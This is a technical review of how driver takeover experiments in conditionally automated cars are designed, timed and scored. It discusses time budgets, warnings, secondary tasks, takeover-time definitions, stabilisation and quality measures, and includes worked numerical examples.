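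These results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a much larger effect for handheld devices than for visual tasks that left the hands free. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks combining looking, thinking and using the hands delayed takeovers more than tasks involving only looking and thinking. The three meta-analyses draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses.

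How much occupied hands delay a takeover depends on what the driver has to do next. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, people felt for shapes inside a bag while the car drove itself. This delayed their takeover by about 0.7 seconds when they had to change lanes, but not when they only had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle, because braking doesn't require free hands. A test of handheld phones that always ends in braking could therefore make the phones seem harmless.

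One way to catch such combinations is to cross the factors, testing every task with every type of event. *When Context Dominates* (2026) does this in a two-by-three design, combining types of hazard with levels of secondary task. One of the tasks is the 2-back, in which people listen to a sequence and compare each item with the one two places earlier. ISO lists standard tasks like this as an alternative to everyday ones such as typing an email. Standard tasks make it easier to compare results between laboratories, but people don't care about them, so a test that uses them can miss the delay that occurs when people care about what they are doing.

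Drivers' incentive to finish a task and their freedom to choose it both affect how they take over. In an experiment by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers earned money for each text they finished typing on a mounted tablet, and the takeover request came when they had only a few characters left. They carried on with about 70 per cent of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. In another study, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds when they had chosen their own task and in 3.0 seconds when the experimenter had imposed a task of the same type. Most researchers impose the task so that everyone is equally busy, which is sensible for comparing tasks but removes drivers' freedom to put the phone down when the road looks difficult.

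### How the automation ends

In most tests, the driver receives a request to take back control. Of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed, 29 used a request, six used silent failures (the automation fails without warning) and one used both. The most common event was an obstruction in the car's own lane. An obstruction gives drivers a clear deadline and a choice between braking and steering, but researchers can learn little from it about how people cope with faded lane markings, where drivers can't see what has gone wrong.

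The reason for the failure can also affect how drivers take over. In one reviewed experiment, some drivers faced a known limit of the system and others faced a malfunction. Those who faced the known limit spent more time beforehand looking at the road and the car's displays, and took over sooner. They could partly predict the event, so their results should not be used to predict how drivers respond to an unforeseen fault.

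The designer also has to decide which actions switch the automation off. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal gave the driver control of both steering and speed, which makes the moment of transfer clear. However, if braking is the only way to take control, the test can't show how often people would have steered first.

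A test has a more serious fault if drivers can see the obstacle before the request. If it comes into view three seconds early and a driver reacts to it after 2.5 seconds, the recorded takeover time is minus half a second. Another driver who waits for the request may have spent those three seconds planning what to do. Neither driver's time measures a response to the request. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 records in which the event and the request came at different moments, including an experiment with a three-second gap. In Gold's simulator, the vehicle in front hid the crash until the request, which avoided the problem.

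### The warning

A takeover request has to reach someone who may be looking at a screen. In the within-study comparisons, people took back control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner with sound or vibration than with a purely visual request, though few studies tested this. That average understates the danger of visual requests. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, distracted drivers noticed them so late that the 95th percentile of reaction times rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds, meaning that one response in 20 took longer than 20.1 seconds.

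Once people can reliably notice a takeover request, refining it further appears to matter much less. Requests that indicated where the hazard was had almost no effect on average takeover time, although they might still help people choose the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues suggest that effort would be better spent preparing and training drivers than inventing new kinds of request.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to test new takeover warnings well. Eighteen people monitored a simulated road for more than 20 minutes before a beep signaled them to take over. The beep came alone, with a peppermint scent, or three seconds after the scent was released.

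| Request | Average takeover time (seconds) | Median (seconds) | Takeover times recorded | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 3.78 | 2.76 | 9 | 6 of 12 |
| Sound and scent together | 3.18 | 2.86 | 11 | 7 of 13 |
| Scent three seconds earlier | 2.12 | 2.23 | 6 | 3 of 8 |

The early scent appears to save more than a second and a half, but the evidence is very weak. Technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and only two people completed all three conditions. Each type of request also had its own version of the scenario, so a difference between scenarios would look like a difference between requests. Only two of the eight people in the early-scent condition remembered smelling anything. Adding scent to the beep shortened the average time but slightly lengthened the median, which suggests the averages are fragile.

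Wang and colleagues acknowledge these faults and don't claim that any of the warnings is better. Their report is still useful because they specify the sound file, its volume and duration, the interval before the request and the five-minute airing between scented trials, so another laboratory could repeat the test and correct it.

### The time budget

People given longer to take over use some of the extra time. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second time budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a slow takeover with a long time budget can mean that the driver was being careful.

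Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined 51 studies in a meta-regression, which fits an equation to the results of many studies. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, they found that shorter takeover times were associated with stronger accelerations, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving* that earlier requests enabled safer responses to conflicts.

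The time budget determines which differences a test can detect. Jarosch and colleagues point out that a very short budget can hide the effects of different tasks, because everybody has to react immediately. A designer unsure which budget to choose can use several. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* used 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, and delivered the request as either a sound alone or a sound with a large on-screen banner. How much time a real car should allow is a separate question, and depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average.

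A time budget also limits the takeover times a test can record. If the car reaches the obstacle after 7 seconds, nobody can have a takeover time of 9 seconds. A report should therefore give the number of people who never reacted alongside the average takeover time.

### Traffic

The meta-analyses differ on whether traffic lengthens or shortens takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened it by 0.49 seconds within studies and by 0.43 seconds in the mixed model. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives an equation in which each step up in traffic volume shortens takeover time by 0.68 seconds.

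The two traffic measures may capture different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the driver had to take another road user into account when choosing what to do. One car in the next lane is enough for that, even on a nearly empty motorway. The Athens equation uses overall traffic volume. Both effects could be real, because heavy traffic may keep people watching the road before the request, while a car alongside gives them one more thing to check after it.

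The disagreement could also come from comparing different studies. Suppose one laboratory tests an empty road with a long time budget and measures a takeover time of 4 seconds, while another tests a busy road with a short budget and measures 2.5. Traffic might add half a second in either laboratory, yet takeovers on the busy road would look 1.5 seconds faster. A meta-regression can adjust for time budget, but not for every feature that differs between laboratories. The Athens equation also adds 2.3 seconds for urgent takeovers, whereas Zhang's model predicts shorter times for them. This second reversal suggests that differences in coding or in the mix of studies explain at least part of the disagreement.

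The within-study result is more relevant to deciding whether to add a car to the next lane because it compares the same test with and without traffic, although it comes from five or fewer studies. A designer who adds the car should keep its position and speed the same for every participant. Otherwise, the gap could be easy for one participant and impossible for another, which would add variation unrelated to automation.

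### How many takeovers each person makes

Repeated takeovers produce more data from fewer people, and 92 of the 129 studies in the Zhang meta-analysis tested the same people in more than one condition. The drawback is that people learn quickly. They took over one second faster the second time, a difference almost as large as the effect of holding a device.

Each person in the Delft experiment took back control nine times, across three levels of traffic and three tasks. The experiment used a Latin square, which spreads the conditions evenly over early and late positions. This makes comparisons between conditions fairer, but most of the takeovers still come from drivers who have already practised. Suppose a driver takes 3.5 seconds the first time and 2.5 seconds on each of the next eight. The average is 2.6 seconds, which is a poor estimate of how long an owner will take in a first emergency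 after months of uneventful driving.

Averaging first and later takeovers together is therefore a mistake if the test is meant to predict that emergency. Practice may also shrink the differences between conditions. In one experiment in Jarosch's review, visual tasks delayed drivers most the first time they met a critical situation. The simplest solution is to score one takeover per person. If that would require too many participants, researchers should report the first takeover separately.

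If people practice responding to a takeover request before the test, the first takeover in the test is not their first. Most of the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed gave people a few minutes of training, which usually included switching between automated and manual driving. People do need to learn the controls, but they can do that by switching the automation on and off themselves, without a takeover request.

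### The manual comparison drive

Drivers in the manual baseline have to meet the same obstacle as drivers using automation, at the same speed and with the same view, for the comparison to be fair. Manual drivers receive no takeover request, so everyone's response has to be timed from the moment the obstacle comes into view. A short manual drive at the start of the session, such as the two-minute drive in *When Context Dominates*, helps people get used to the simulator but can't serve as the baseline.

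The manual drive should also last as long as the automated one. In an experiment described by Jarosch and colleagues, people became drowsier both when driving manually and when sitting idle in an automated car. If researchers compared a fresh manual driver with someone who had spent half an hour in automation, they would attribute some ordinary tiredness to the automation.

If the same people do both drives, practice from the first can also distort the comparison. Suppose drivers take 3.0 seconds to respond to an event after automation and 2.5 seconds when driving manually, and that meeting the event a second time saves one second. If the automated drive comes first, the results will be 3.0 and 1.5 seconds, and automation will seem to add 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5. If the manual drive comes first, the automated response will take 2.0 seconds and the manual one 2.5, so automation will seem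 to help. Having half the drivers start with each drive cancels this error on average, but using a separate group for each drive avoids it.

### A complete specification

The following test asks how much longer drivers with a phone in their hands take to respond to a blocked motorway lane than people driving by hand. It has three groups:

- **Phone:** the car drives while the person types messages.
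- **Automation only:** the car drives and the person has no set task.
- **Manual:** the person drives throughout.

A common rule of thumb for the number of participants per group is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference of interest)². This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the .05 level. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1 second and a half-second difference matters, each group needs 64 people. The 1-second standard deviation is an assumption, which a pilot study should replace with a measured value.

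| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 192 licensed drivers, including some over 80, with similar ages in each group. Assign them to groups at random. Exclude anyone who has taken part in a takeover study. |
| Instructions | Tell everyone that the study is about motorway driving. Tell the two automated groups that they need not watch the road and that the car will alert them if it needs them. Don't say whether or when this will happen, and don't ask for speed. |
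| Practice | Ten minutes of steering, braking and changing lanes, with no hazard. The automated groups also switch the automation on and off and hear the request once while parked. |
| Length of drive | Between 25 and 35 minutes at 120 km/h, with the end point drawn at random. Use the same set of end points for all three groups. |
| Activity | The phone group answers ordinary messages on a handheld phone, without payment, and may stop at any time. |
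| Event | A van ahead hides a stationary car. The van swerves away when the participant's car is 7 seconds from the stationary car at its current speed. |
| Warning | A repeated tone and an icon behind the steering wheel, starting at the moment the stationary car comes into view. |
| Automation after the request | It holds its lane and speed until the driver steers or brakes. It has no emergency braking. |
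| Time budget | 7 seconds, or 233 metres at 120 km/h. |
| Traffic | One car in the next lane, 20 metres behind the participant and travelling at the same speed. |
| Takeovers | One per person. |
| Records | Time from the moment the stationary car comes into view to the first deliberate action, any action before that moment, collisions, people who never respond, and whether people say afterwards that they expected the event. |
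| Main comparison | Phone group against manual group, chosen before the test begins. |

The van swerves when the driver is a fixed time from the obstacle, because manual drivers won't all keep to 120 km/h. If it swerved at a fixed distance of 233 metres, a driver at 110 km/h would have 7.6 seconds, which is more than a faster driver would get. A pilot run should check that even drivers who sit high in the seat can't see the stationary car past the van. The test car has no automatic emergency braking, which makes the test harsher than driving a production car but shows what drivers do without help.

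Suppose the average response times are 3.4 seconds for the phone group, 2.8 for the automation-only group and 2.3 for the manual group. The phone users respond 1.1 seconds later than the manual drivers, and their car travels another 37 metres in that time. Judging by the automation-only group, about 0.5 seconds of the delay comes from the automation and 0.6 from the phone, so a holder that freed people's hands might remove some of the delay, but probably not all of it. If three of the 64 phone users never responded, the 3.4-second average covers only the other 61, and the main result should include the three as well.

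## Timing the takeover

The test above times each driver from when a stationary car comes into view to the first deliberate action. The experimenter still has to decide what counts as deliberate. A driver may take a second or more to grip the wheel, press a button and start to turn, and researchers have used each of these actions as the end of the takeover time.

### Where the clock starts

Researchers mostly agree that takeover time starts at the takeover request. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found that this starting point was used consistently. Software can log the moment of the request exactly, and ISO also treats it as the start of the driver's transition.

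When a takeover request comes in stages, the measured takeover time depends on which stage the timing starts from. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, gave 20 drivers in a simulator at the University of Iowa 30 seconds' notice of a motorway exit. The car showed an informational message, then a cautionary alert 10 seconds later and an urgent one 10 seconds after that. The largest group of drivers took control an average of 22.37 seconds after the first message. This was 2.37 seconds after the urgent alert, so they had probably chosen to wait rather than reacted slowly. Researchers should therefore report the time from each stage.

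The test above starts timing at the hazard instead, so that it can include manual drivers. When a tyre goes flat or the steering breaks and the automation issues no request, ISO similarly allows timing to start at the first sign of the failure that the driver could perceive.

Some takeover requests come too late to be a useful starting point for timing the driver's response. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes in situations their systems couldn't handle. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who noticed the drift and corrected it a second before the request would have a negative takeover time or none at all. If timing started when the drift began, that driver's response could be measured in the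 same way as anyone else's.

When automation fails silently, researchers need to separate the time to notice from the time to respond. Suppose a car starts following the wrong lane markings at zero seconds and visibly leaves the centre of its lane at 1.5 seconds. The driver looks up from a phone at 4.0 seconds and steers at 4.8 seconds. The takeover time is 4.8 seconds when measured from the malfunction, but even an attentive driver would have had nothing to see for the first 1.5 seconds. The driver then took another 2.5 seconds to look up and 0.8 seconds to steer.

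The last split is the hardest to measure because noticing leaves no definite trace. For someone absorbed in a phone, the first look at the road is roughly the earliest they could have noticed, unless they felt the car move. A Level 2 driver already watching the road has no first look to time. The experimenter could ask people to press a button as soon as they notice a fault, as in the early tracking experiments, but this warns them to expect one. Asking them afterwards, while replaying the recording, avoids the warning but relies on memory. Neither method is very good, so it is safer to report the total time as well as the two parts.

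### Where the clock stops

A hypothetical driver is typing on a phone when the car, travelling at 120 km/h, requests a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The driver looks up, takes the wheel, checks the mirror, switches the automation off with a button and changes lanes. The table gives invented times for this driver, along with Cao and colleagues' stages and the number of papers that used each stopping point.

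| The clock stops when the driver | Stage | Papers (of 71) | Example (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away from the other task | Orientation | 3 | 0.5 |
| Looks at the road | Orientation | 6 | 0.9 |
| Starts to move a hand | Orientation | 2 | 1.1 |
| Has a hand on the wheel or a foot on the pedal | Initialisation | 14 | 1.7 |
| Looks in the side mirror | Initialisation | 3 | 1.9 |
| Switches the automation off | Initialisation | 30 | 2.1 |
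| Makes a first deliberate manoeuvre | Initialisation | 25 | 2.6 |
| Finishes changing lanes | Action execution | 3 | 4.8 |

Some papers used several of these measures, so the counts add up to more than 71. Two other measures, each used in one paper, also time the first look ahead. Cao and colleagues included only papers that measured the quality of the takeover as well as its timing, so the counts may not be typical of papers that measured time alone.

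In the orientation stage, the driver notices the takeover request and turns to the road, largely by reflex. The initialisation stage begins once the driver has taken in enough to choose an action, and it covers the first conscious responses. In the action execution stage, the driver carries out the manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues end this stage at a defined point, such as when the centre of the car crosses the lane line.

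Most takeovers don't divide neatly into these stages. Cao and colleagues count putting a hand on the wheel as part of the second stage, but drivers often reach for the wheel before they have chosen an action.

The choice of stopping point can also change which driver looks faster. Suppose a second driver grabs the wheel at 1.2 seconds, checks the mirror twice, and starts to steer at 3.4 seconds. This driver is half a second faster than the first if timing stops when a hand touches the wheel, but 0.8 seconds slower if it stops at the first deliberate manoeuvre. No fixed correction can convert one measure into the other, so a review that averages them may misestimate both the typical takeover time and the effect of a warning or a task.

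Thirty papers measured takeover time up to the moment the automation switched off, making this the most common endpoint. Depending on the simulator, the driver might switch it off with a button, a pedal or the wheel. Cao and colleagues count these papers separately because the papers don't define how far the driver had to move a control. The measured time therefore depends partly on a setting in the simulator's software that readers may not know.

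A button press is at least unambiguous, and researchers still use it. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed how long 27 drivers took to press a "takeover" button after a warning. Reaction times did not differ significantly (p = .19) between a scenario with a clear road ahead and one in which the driver had to leave the motorway by a ramp. But the drivers had to press the same button in both scenarios, so this is weak evidence that a ramp makes no difference to a takeover. Timing the drivers until they steered or braked might have shown a difference.

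### How far the wheel has to turn

Researchers time the first deliberate manoeuvre by setting one threshold for the steering wheel and another for the brake pedal, then stopping the clock when the driver crosses either one. The steering thresholds that Cao and colleagues list range from 0.25° to 10°, and the brake thresholds from 0.036 to 10 per cent of the pedal's range.

With a low threshold, an accidental movement can count as the takeover. Suppose that the driver in the example nudges the wheel by 0.4° on taking hold of it at 1.7 seconds, then turns it past 2° at 2.6 seconds and past 10° at 3.2 seconds. Thresholds of 0.25°, 2° and 10° would give takeover times of 1.7, 2.6 and 3.2 seconds. The first is really the time taken to grab the wheel. The choice of threshold alone can change the result by 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels 50 metres.

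A high steering-angle threshold makes drivers who steer gently seem slow to take over. A driver who turns the wheel quickly might go from 2° to 10° in 0.6 seconds, but one who turns it at 4° per second would need 2 seconds. Changing lanes on a motorway takes only small movements of the wheel, so a careful driver might do it without reaching 10°.

The two thresholds also need to be similarly easy to reach. One study in Cao's list combined 8° of steering with 0.1 per cent of braking, so a very light touch on the pedal ended the timing, but a driver who steered had to turn the wheel a long way. Another combined 1° with 10 per cent, which has roughly the opposite effect. In either study, a difference in takeover time between people who braked and people who steered could come from the thresholds alone.

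The most common choice is 2° or 10 per cent, whichever comes first. Gold and colleagues used these values in a 2013 experiment that had 671 citations on Google Scholar, according to *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022). The values are a reasonable compromise, large enough to exclude most nudges and small enough to detect a gentle lane change. But they are probably popular more because Gold and colleagues used them than because of evidence that they identify deliberate actions better than 3° or 8 per cent would. The main reason to use them now is to allow comparison with the many existing results based on them.

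Even a stated threshold can be ambiguous. On a bend, the automation may already be holding the wheel at 5°, so the 2° has to be a change from the wheel's position at the request. If the automation keeps steering after the request, it can produce that change by itself. Steering torque, the turning force on the wheel, is better suited to telling the driver's effort from the automation's. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) uses a steering torque above 2.0 newton-metres or a brake pedal pressed by more than 5 per cent. However, a takeover time based on torque isn't directly comparable with one based on the 2° change.

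### The ISO definition and its two readings

According to Liang and colleagues, ISO defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. They find that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some take it to mean that the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that activates manual driving. Others take it to mean the first conscious steering or braking, usually steering past 2° or braking past 10 per cent.

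Liang and colleagues choose the second reading. They cite two studies in which the time to become physically ready did not change significantly across takeover situations, perhaps because reaching for the controls is mostly a reflex. A measure that hardly varies is little help in finding out what makes takeovers harder. Conscious inputs should reveal more about how drivers decide what to do.

ISO's own text doesn't fit either reading exactly. In its guidance on experiments, ISO describes the time component of takeover performance as the response time of a "significant driver intervention" to the request. In such an intervention, the driver asks for manual control by steering, braking or pressing a button. Maggi and colleagues point out that just putting hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals doesn't qualify, but in SAE's 2016 definitions the driver's takeover response starts with these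 movements. The driver in the example takes over at 1.7 seconds according to SAE, at 2.1 according to ISO because of the button press, and at 2.6 on Liang's preferred reading.

The British standards body BSI (2023) ends takeover time at a "significant intentional intervention", and the European taxonomy entry *Takeover time* (FAME, 2025) uses the same words. The word "intentional" excludes an accidental nudge, but a recording of the wheel's angle doesn't show what the driver intended, so someone still has to choose a threshold. Both bodies also accept an override switch as an intervention. People who follow the definition can therefore get different times from the same driver.

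According to Maggi and colleagues, ISO also defines several related intervals. *Intervention time* is how long the driver needs to carry out the manoeuvre. *Driving recovery time* is takeover time plus intervention time. *System deactivation time* runs from the request until the automation is fully off, which may be later than the button press if the car waits until it is safe to hand over control. *Remaining action time* is the part of the time budget left after the driving recovery time.

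Gold and colleagues had already used "remaining action time" differently, for the time between the driver's first intervention and the system's limit. If takeover time ends at the 2° turn, the driver in the example has 4.4 seconds of remaining action time by Gold's definition but only 2.2 by ISO's, which excludes the 2.2 seconds spent changing lanes. Anyone who compares the two figures without checking the definitions could conclude that one system gives drivers twice as much room for error as another.

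### The return to stable driving

The last point at which timing can stop is the driver's return to their normal standard of manual driving. ISO (2018) judges this against the driver's own average, and warns that the end of the manoeuvre can be hard to identify because it merges gradually into the recovery. Stabilisation time starts at the takeover request, but many studies count only from the takeover itself, so their figures need the takeover time added.

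The Iowa experiment suggests that drivers may need another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal after physically taking control. The drivers played a trivia quiz on a tablet during two half-hour drives. When the car prompted them to take over before roadworks, missing lane lines, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle, they pressed the transfer button or the brake after 4.13 seconds on average. Schwarz and colleagues tracked their gaze and steering for up to a minute afterward. Drivers often took more than 20 seconds to resume looking at the road ahead as much as normal. Rapid steering corrections varied more from driver to driver in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30.

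The range of 15 to 25 seconds appears to come from subtracting about 5 seconds for the takeover from Schwarz's figures of 20 and 30 seconds. But those figures were already measured from the start of manual driving, so the gap would be closer to 20 to 30 seconds.

However, the method may have exaggerated how long drivers took to return their eyes to the road. Gaze was measured as a running average over 17 seconds, and the target was to spend 70 per cent of that time looking at the road ahead. If each average covers the previous 17 seconds, the first ones after the takeover include time spent on the quiz. A driver who had not looked at the road at all before the takeover, and then looked at it 80 per cent of the time, would take about 15 seconds to reach the target (17 × 0.7 ÷ 0.8). Some drivers never reached it, and Schwarz and colleagues estimated their times by extending the trend. The experiment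 is good evidence that recovery continues well after the takeover, but not of exactly how long it lasts.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used a much larger dataset of 704 takeovers from two simulator studies. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove along a city road. Gruden and colleagues divided the time after each takeover into windows of 2 or 5 seconds, with a new window starting every 2 seconds. They treated a measure as stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one.

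| Measure | Stable from (seconds after takeover) |
|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 2 |
| Pupil size | 6 |
| Variation in steering angle | 8 |
| Speed | 8 with 5-second windows, 10 with 2-second windows |
| Heart rate | 10, with 5-second windows only |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | Not within the period measured |

These results suggest that drivers can steer steadily while their bodies are still reacting to the takeover. Gruden and colleagues suspect that such drivers would cope worse with a second emergency, though they did not test this.

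The 8-second figure for steering is harder to interpret. Gruden and colleagues looked for the point at which the average stopped changing, so drivers who settled into worse steering than usual would still count as stable. The last window also started only 12 seconds after the takeover, too soon to detect a slower recovery. In another study they describe, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes. The road may also have affected the result. Each drive included takeovers for pedestrian crossings, a lane change at a junction, a school area and parking. Drivers have to turn the wheel to change lanes or park, however well they have recovered.

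Asking drivers when they feel in control gives longer times than measuring from the steering wheel. In three studies by Kim and others, which Gruden and colleagues summarise, drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, on average 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds after the takeover. These times may be longer because drivers wait until the car has been steady for a while before they say so.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, tested 15 drivers who had to steer around an obstacle. They describe almost no steering in the first second, overcorrection between 2 and 6 seconds, and stable control after that. They illustrate the pattern with one novice, one ordinary and one skilled driver. The 6 seconds seem to be counted from the takeover instruction, which would make this recovery much faster than Gruden's. But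 "stable" here means that drivers had stopped making large steering movements after the obstacle, which is easier than returning to normal driving.

A stricter method would compare each driver with their own manual driving. Suppose that, when driving manually on the same road, the driver in the example has a steering variation of between 0.6° and 1.4° in every 5-second window. These are the values after the takeover:

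| Window (seconds after takeover) | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | 30–35 | 35–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering variation | 4.8° | 3.1° | 1.9° | 1.3° | 1.6° | 1.2° | 1.1° | 1.3° |

The driver first returns to the normal range 15 seconds after the takeover, but leaves it again in the next window. If one normal window is enough, the stabilisation time is 17.6 seconds from the request, including the 2.6 seconds to take over. If the driver has to stay in the range for three windows in a row, the time is 27.6 seconds. Requiring three windows is more reliable because a single one can look normal by chance, but the recording must run long enough to include them.

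### What to report

Papers use the same name for different measures. According to Maggi and colleagues, Gold's 2013 paper used "take-over time" to mean how much warning the driver received, which is now usually called the time budget. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses the term for the time from the driver's takeover to the collision. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* includes stabilisation in "total takeover time". For the driver in the example, these three definitions give 7.0, 4.4 and 27.6 seconds, whereas the usual one gives 2.6. Definitions of "reaction time" also differ. Cao and colleagues found one paper that ended it at the first manoeuvre and another that ended it when the driver's hands were on the wheel.

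For other researchers to compare or recalculate the times, a report needs to state:

- **The start:** the event that starts the clock, when the hazard became visible relative to it, and the time of each stage if the request had several.
- **The stop:** the control that the driver had to move, how far or how hard, and the position from which the experimenter measured the movement.
- **The switch-off:** every way the driver could turn the automation off, the threshold for each, and any delay before the driver had full control.
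- **Silent failures:** when the malfunction began, when an attentive driver could first have seen or felt it, and what the experimenter took as a sign that the driver had noticed.
- **Stabilisation:** the measure, the length of each window, the normal range, how long the driver had to stay within it, and how long the recording lasted.
- **Missing times:** how many people never acted, acted before the clock started, or had not stabilised when the recording ended.

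Simulators usually record the wheel and pedals continuously, so timing the takeover to several end points takes little extra work. Readers can compare a paper with most earlier work if it reports when the driver's hands reach the wheel, when the automation switches off, and when the wheel turns 2° or a pedal moves 10 per cent. Publishing the recordings as well lets other researchers apply whichever threshold they need.

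For the driver in the example, the entry might read: "The request sounded as the obstacle came into view, 7 seconds ahead. The driver had a hand on the wheel at 1.7 seconds and switched the automation off by button at 2.1 seconds. At 2.6 seconds, the wheel had turned 2° from its position at the request. The driver did not brake. Steering variation returned to the driver's manual range at 27.6 seconds and stayed there for three 5-second windows."

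## Scoring the quality of the takeover

A driver who first turns the wheel at 2.6 seconds may go on to change lanes smoothly or lose control of the car. Researchers distinguish these outcomes mostly by the car's speed, position and pedal movements, which a simulator already records. They report these measures less often than takeover time. All 36 simulator studies in the review by Soares and colleagues gave takeover times, but only nine gave a time to collision and eight a crash rate.

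### What the car's movements show

Cao and colleagues found dozens of quality measures in the 71 papers they reviewed. The table gives the main ones. In it, aₓ is acceleration or braking along the road, aᵧ is sideways acceleration, and y is the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

| Measure | Formula | Usual window | What a bad value means | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Drivers who hit something ÷ all drivers | Request to end of manoeuvre | The driver failed to avoid the hazard | 7 |
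| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance to obstacle ÷ closing speed | Request to end of manoeuvre | Low: the driver escaped late | 17 |
| Minimum time to lane crossing | Smallest value of distance to lane line ÷ sideways speed towards it | Manual driving after the takeover | Low: the car nearly left its lane | 2 |
| Peak acceleration | Largest value of √(aₓ² + aᵧ²) | Manual driving after the takeover | High: the tyres were close to losing grip | 3 (more used one direction only) |
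| Peak jerk | Largest change in acceleration per second | Manual driving after the takeover | High: the car moved abruptly | 1 |
| Variation in lane position | Standard deviation of y | Manual driving after the takeover | High: the car weaved | 19 |
| Steering reversals | Turns of at least a set angle one way and then back, per minute | Start to end of the event | High: the driver kept correcting | 8 |
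| Brake input | Largest pedal movement, as a share of its range | Takeover manoeuvre | High: the driver braked in a hurry | 1 |

Collisions are the easiest measure to interpret, but in most tests too few drivers crash to compare groups. If two of 30 drivers crash in one group and four of 30 in another, chance could easily explain the difference. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (*Highly automated driving*, 2025) avoided this problem by adapting a scenario in which 59 per cent of drivers had crashed in an earlier study. A stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane, drivers had 8 seconds to respond, and two faster cars were approaching on the left. Three seconds after the takeover request, the nearer car was in the driver's blind spot. Of 113 drivers, 50 crashed, most of them into that car.

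The count excludes five other drivers because of technical problems or failures such as swerving onto the emergency lane, losing control or never responding, so it may understate how many takeovers failed.

Time to collision also gives a score to drivers who don't crash. It assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed, and researchers disagree about how low a value is dangerous. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) lists proposed limits between 1 and 4 seconds and adds that drivers often reach them in harmless situations. The usual version also covers only the obstacle ahead, so it would have missed most of the crashes in Schnebelen's experiment.

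When there is no obstacle, researchers can use time to lane crossing instead. A car that is 0.9 metres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s would reach it in 3 seconds.

Peak acceleration shows how much of the tyres' grip the driver used. On a dry road, tyres lose grip at roughly 8 to 10 m/s². Cao and colleagues describe the combined value as the geometric mean of the lengthwise and sideways accelerations, which must be a mistake. The geometric mean of 8 m/s² of braking and no sideways acceleration is zero, whereas the formula in the table gives 8. Jerk is how quickly the acceleration changes, and it mainly measures comfort.

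Variation in lane position is the most popular measure and probably the easiest to misuse. If a driver spends half the measurement window in the middle of one lane and half in the middle of the next, 3.6 metres away, the standard deviation is about 1.8 metres. For a driver who stays in one lane, it might be 0.2 metres. A perfect lane change therefore looks like severe weaving unless the window starts after it. For a similar reason, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) analyses steering angles separately for the event that required a lane change. The standard deviation also misses constant errors, since it is zero for a driver who holds a steady course half a metre off centre, so it helps to report the average distance from the centre too.

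The number of steering reversals depends on the smallest angle that counts as one. A driver who keeps making 1° corrections may have dozens of reversals a minute with a threshold of 0.5° and none with a threshold of 2°. Brake input is hard to interpret for a different reason, because hard braking is sometimes the right response. In an experiment cited by Cao and colleagues, drivers pressed the brake pedal harder when they had less time. They may have had poorer control, or they may just have needed to stop sooner.

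### Two drivers and one obstacle

Suppose two cars, each travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), request a takeover 210 metres before a stationary obstacle, giving each driver a time budget of 7 seconds.

Driver A starts braking at 2 seconds and decelerates at 8 m/s². The car covers 60 metres before braking and another 56 while braking (30² ÷ (2 × 8)), so it stops about 94 metres short.

Driver B checks the mirror, sees that the next lane is free and starts to change lanes at 3.5 seconds. The car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² for the first half of the manoeuvre and at the same rate in the opposite direction for the second half. Moving over one 3.6-metre lane takes 2 × √(3.6 ÷ 2), or about 2.7 seconds, so B is settled in the new lane at about 6.2 seconds.

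| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 5.0 s | 0.8 s |
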